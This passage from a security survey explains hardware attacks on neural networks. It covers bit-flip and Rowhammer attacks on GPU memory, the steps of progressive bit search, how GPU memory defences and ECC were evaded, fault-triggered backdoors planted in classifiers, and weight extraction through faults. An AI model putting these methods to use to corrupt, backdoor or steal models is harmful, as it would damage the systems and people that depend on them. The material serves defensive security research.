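The damage from a bit flip also depends on the number format of the weights. In VGG-16, which used 32-bit floating-point weights, 42.1% of the sampled weights were vulnerable to a flip of one particular bit. A random flip would therefore hit such a bit about once in 76 attempts, and about 50 random flips would have a roughly even chance of causing serious damage. Integer weights are much safer, because a flip can change an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps. When Hong and colleagues converted a small digit classifier to 8-bit weights, they found no single flip that met their definition of damage.

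A neural network's tolerance of errors also protects it against faults in the arithmetic. In *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) fired a laser at an opened ATmega328P, the 8-bit microcontroller that Batina and colleagues later measured, while it was calculating a neuron's activation function. This made the chip skip one instruction. With ReLU, the program then continued into the instructions that set the output to 0. With sigmoid, skipping a minus sign changed an output of y to 1 − y, and with tanh it changed y to −y. Faults in softmax produced either no output or invalid numbers.

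Breier and colleagues then simulated these faults in larger networks that recognised handwritten digits. To make more than half the answers wrong, the attacker had to disturb at least half the neurons in the last hidden layer if they used sigmoid or tanh, and three quarters if they used ReLU. In a layer of 80 neurons, that means 40 or 60 faults during a single inference. The laser experiments had injected only one fault into each calculation of an activation function.

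An attacker who knows the weights can do far more damage with far fewer faults. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, introduced a method called progressive bit search to find the most damaging bits. *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023) describes the steps:

1. Run the network on a batch of examples and calculate how strongly its error depends on each bit of its weights.
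2. In each layer, flip the most influential bits and record how much the error grows.
3. Keep the flip that increases the error most, then repeat until the network is bad enough.

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reports that flipping 13 of the 93 million bits in a version of ResNet-18 with low-precision weights cut its accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. Low-precision weights therefore protect against single random flips but not against a handful of chosen ones. *BARE-AI* also reports that fewer than ten flips can ruin a version of Llama 3.2 1B, the language model measured in *Kraken*.

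The original bit search was a simulation that assumed the attacker could flip any bit. In real memory, only certain cells can be flipped, and each usually flips in only one direction. *DeepHammer* (2020) added this restriction to the search. It goes through the most damaging bits in order and skips any for which the victim's memory has no suitable cell. The attacker therefore has to know the weights and also map the memory's weak cells.

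### Rowhammer reaches the GPU

Tajik and Ganji noted that researchers had demonstrated most remote processor attacks on CPUs and had not yet tried them on GPUs. They thought faults might be harder to exploit on a GPU because it allocates memory and cores unpredictably.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. A GPU takes about four times as long as a CPU to read from memory, so one thread could not access rows fast enough to flip bits. Many threads running in parallel reached almost 500,000 row accesses per refresh period, about five times as many as one thread. The memory also had a defence that refreshes the neighbours of heavily used rows early, but it could track only 16 rows in each bank (a section of the memory chip), so the attack hammered 17 or more.

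Tests of four memory banks produced eight bit flips. To use one against a neural network, the attacker reserves a large area of memory, finds a bit that flips, and releases the piece containing it just before the victim loads the network. The memory manager used in the tests, which is common in machine-learning software, immediately assigned the released piece to the victim.

Two of the four flips tested landed on the top exponent bit of 16-bit weights. Each of these reduced the average accuracy of five image classifiers from 71.3% to less than 0.1%. The other two landed in the mantissa and had almost no effect. The attacker did not need to know which weights were vulnerable. They moved the network to a new random position for each attempt, and eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of its accuracy on average. None of the flips could hit the top exponent bit of 32-bit weights.

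Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080. Those cards may have more resistant memory or better defences, and the A100's built-in error correction could have hidden single flips.

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits so that the hardware can correct one wrong bit in a group and detect two. The A6000 supports ECC, but the researchers had left it off. Turning it on used about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10%. The researchers expected ECC to stop their attack, and Nvidia recommended it as the main defence.

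ECC soon stopped being sufficient. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) hammered the rows next to the target harder than the decoy rows used to evade the memory's defence. On four Nvidia cards, including the A6000, they found between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with about 16 in *GPUHammer*. With so many flips, some fall in the same ECC group. In the banks they tested, 387 groups had two flips and 2 groups had three. ECC cannot correct two flips in a group, and it may miss three or make them worse.

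With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stops every program on the GPU until somebody resets it. The GPU takes about ten milliseconds to stop, and the attacker's program can still use the corrupted data during that time. The researchers used this delay, along with errors that ECC missed, to gain unauthorized privileges.

These results apply to GDDR6 memory. In an article on two other GPU attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, Tom's Hardware reports that researchers found most of the 25 GDDR6 cards they tested vulnerable but could not compromise cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7. Server GPUs such as the A100 use HBM instead. Researchers had not demonstrated Rowhammer on GPUs with HBM when Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) published *GPUBreach* in May.

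### A fault as a secret trigger

An attacker can also prepare the network in advance so that one particular fault has a large effect. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network give the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger is present, usually a small mark in the picture. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, July 2026) uses a physical fault as the trigger instead.

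In one fault-injection attack, researchers first looked for a fault they could repeat on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller. An electromagnetic pulse during one multiply-accumulate instruction in the second convolutional layer sometimes changed a single output byte to 127. They then edited the weights of a digit classifier so that a 127 in that position made it output "7". In other versions, they planted a similar rule by tampering with the training data.

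Pulses aimed at that instruction produced the right fault in 13% of attempts, and the first success took a median of six tries. Every time the right fault occurred, the network output "7". Without the fault, it classified 97.4% of the test digits correctly. One such fault did not change the accuracy of an unmodified network, so the effect came from the planted rule.

The researchers also ran four common backdoor detectors on networks they had tampered with during training. All four detected the backdoor in the digit classifier when the trigger was a changed pixel, but only one did when the trigger was a fault in the second layer. None detected the fault-triggered backdoor in a network for small colour pictures. Most of these detectors look for suspicious patterns in the input, which the fault doesn't change.

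The attacker needs a chance to tamper with the network before it reaches the device, a copy of the board to practise on, and physical access during the attack. The target was a microcontroller. Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier entries on physical faults in neural networks. Of these, 12 concern microcontrollers, four concern FPGAs, and one concerns a dedicated AI accelerator, Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2. As with passive attacks on weights, much of the evidence on fault injection comes from chips that are easier to attack than accelerators.

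### The two kinds side by side

| | Passive attack | Fault injection |
|---|---|---|
| What it harms | Secrecy of the architecture, weights or inputs | Usually the correctness of answers, or whether the system runs at all |
| Access | A probe, or a program or circuit on shared hardware | Similar, but the attacker must also be able to disturb the hardware |
| Prior knowledge | For weights, the architecture and inputs; often a copy of the device | Little for random faults; weights and weak memory cells for chosen flips |
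| Number of observations | Often one trace for layers; hundreds to millions for weights | One fault can be enough, after many attempts to find the right place or time |
| Visibility to the victim | Answers stay the same, though probes or unusual cache activity may leave signs | Wrong answers, resets or memory errors, unless the fault affects only chosen cases |
| Effect of tolerance for error | Helps, because an imprecise copy can work well | Absorbs many random faults, but not chosen ones |

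Fault injection is harder than the number of observations suggests. In *GPUHammer*, one bit flip was enough to ruin a network, but the researchers first had to work out how the GPU arranges its memory, get past its defence and search for weak cells. They could do all of this in their own part of the memory before the victim started using the GPU, whereas a passive attacker who wants the weights usually has to keep measuring while the victim's network runs.

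Victims are also more likely to notice fault injection than a passive attack. Rahaman and colleagues propose adding counters to an accelerator that track, for example, how many of a layer's outputs are zero, and using a small classifier to flag unusual readings. This method detected bit flips with up to 98% accuracy in image models and 74% to 95% in language models, and slowed inference by about 10%. A passive attacker doesn't change these values, so the counters would not reveal a probe or a spy program.

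A network's tolerance for error protects it from sabotage mainly when the attacker cannot choose where the faults occur. An attacker can use bit search to find the few places where the network has no tolerance, or create such a place with a fault-triggered backdoor.

### Where the division fails

Cryptographers used faults to break systems that rely on secret keys long before anyone tried them on neural networks. Hommes and colleagues describe an attack on RSA, a widely used encryption and signature method, in which an attacker could forge signatures using one correct and one faulty signature. Comparing correct and faulty results can also reveal a neural network's weights.

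In *SNIFF*, short for "sign bit flip fault", Breier, Jap and colleagues (2020) proposed using such faults to recover a network's weights. The neuron from the first section has inputs 3, 2 and 1 and weights 5, −4 and 2, so its total is 15 − 8 + 2 = 9. If a fault reverses the sign of the first product, the total becomes −15 − 8 + 2 = −21. The difference of 30 is twice the first product, so that product is 15. Since the input is 3, the weight must be 5.

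*SNIFF* applies to networks made by adding a new layer to a public network. The attacker can download the public part, calculate what it passes to the new layer, and then use faults to find the new layer's parameters. Tajik and Ganji cite *SNIFF* and three passive attacks as examples of network extraction. Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier entries, two of which also used faults to extract models, one with a laser and the other with electromagnetic pulses.

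Rowhammer can also reveal a victim's data without changing it. Whether a weak cell flips depends partly on the bits in the neighbouring rows, so an attacker can put their own data in weak cells, hammer, and infer the victim's neighbouring bits from which cells flip. *DeepSteal* used Rowhammer this way to leak bits of a network's weights. *GPUHammer* found the same dependence on neighbouring bits in GPU memory and suggested that it could leak data, but did not test this.

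*GPUBreach* uses Rowhammer to flip a bit in a page table, which records which parts of the GPU's memory a program may use. The attacker's program can then read and change everything in that memory. The researchers used this access to leak a language model's weights without having to infer them from noisy traces, though they had ECC turned off. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, gives Rowhammer its own category but matches it to "model extraction" in the list of attacks kept by NIST, the US standards institute.

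Passive measurements can also provide information that a fault attack needs. *GPUHammer* used small delays in memory access to find which addresses shared a bank. *GPUBreach* timed memory requests to detect when the GPU created a new page table, in order to steer that table to a weak cell. Breier and colleagues pointed out that a power or electromagnetic trace can reveal which activation function a chip uses, and so which fault to inject. Hommes and colleagues assume that an attacker can use such traces to time the pulse that injects the fault, although in their experiments the board sent a signal when the target operation began.

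Identifying the architecture may be enough to plan an attack on the weights. Hong and colleagues retrained public networks to recognise traffic signs and flowers, leaving the first ten layers unchanged. Every vulnerable weight they found in those layers of a public network was also vulnerable in the retrained version. An attacker who recognised the public network from the victim's cache activity, as DeepRecon does, could therefore download it and search it for damaging bits without extracting any weights from the victim.
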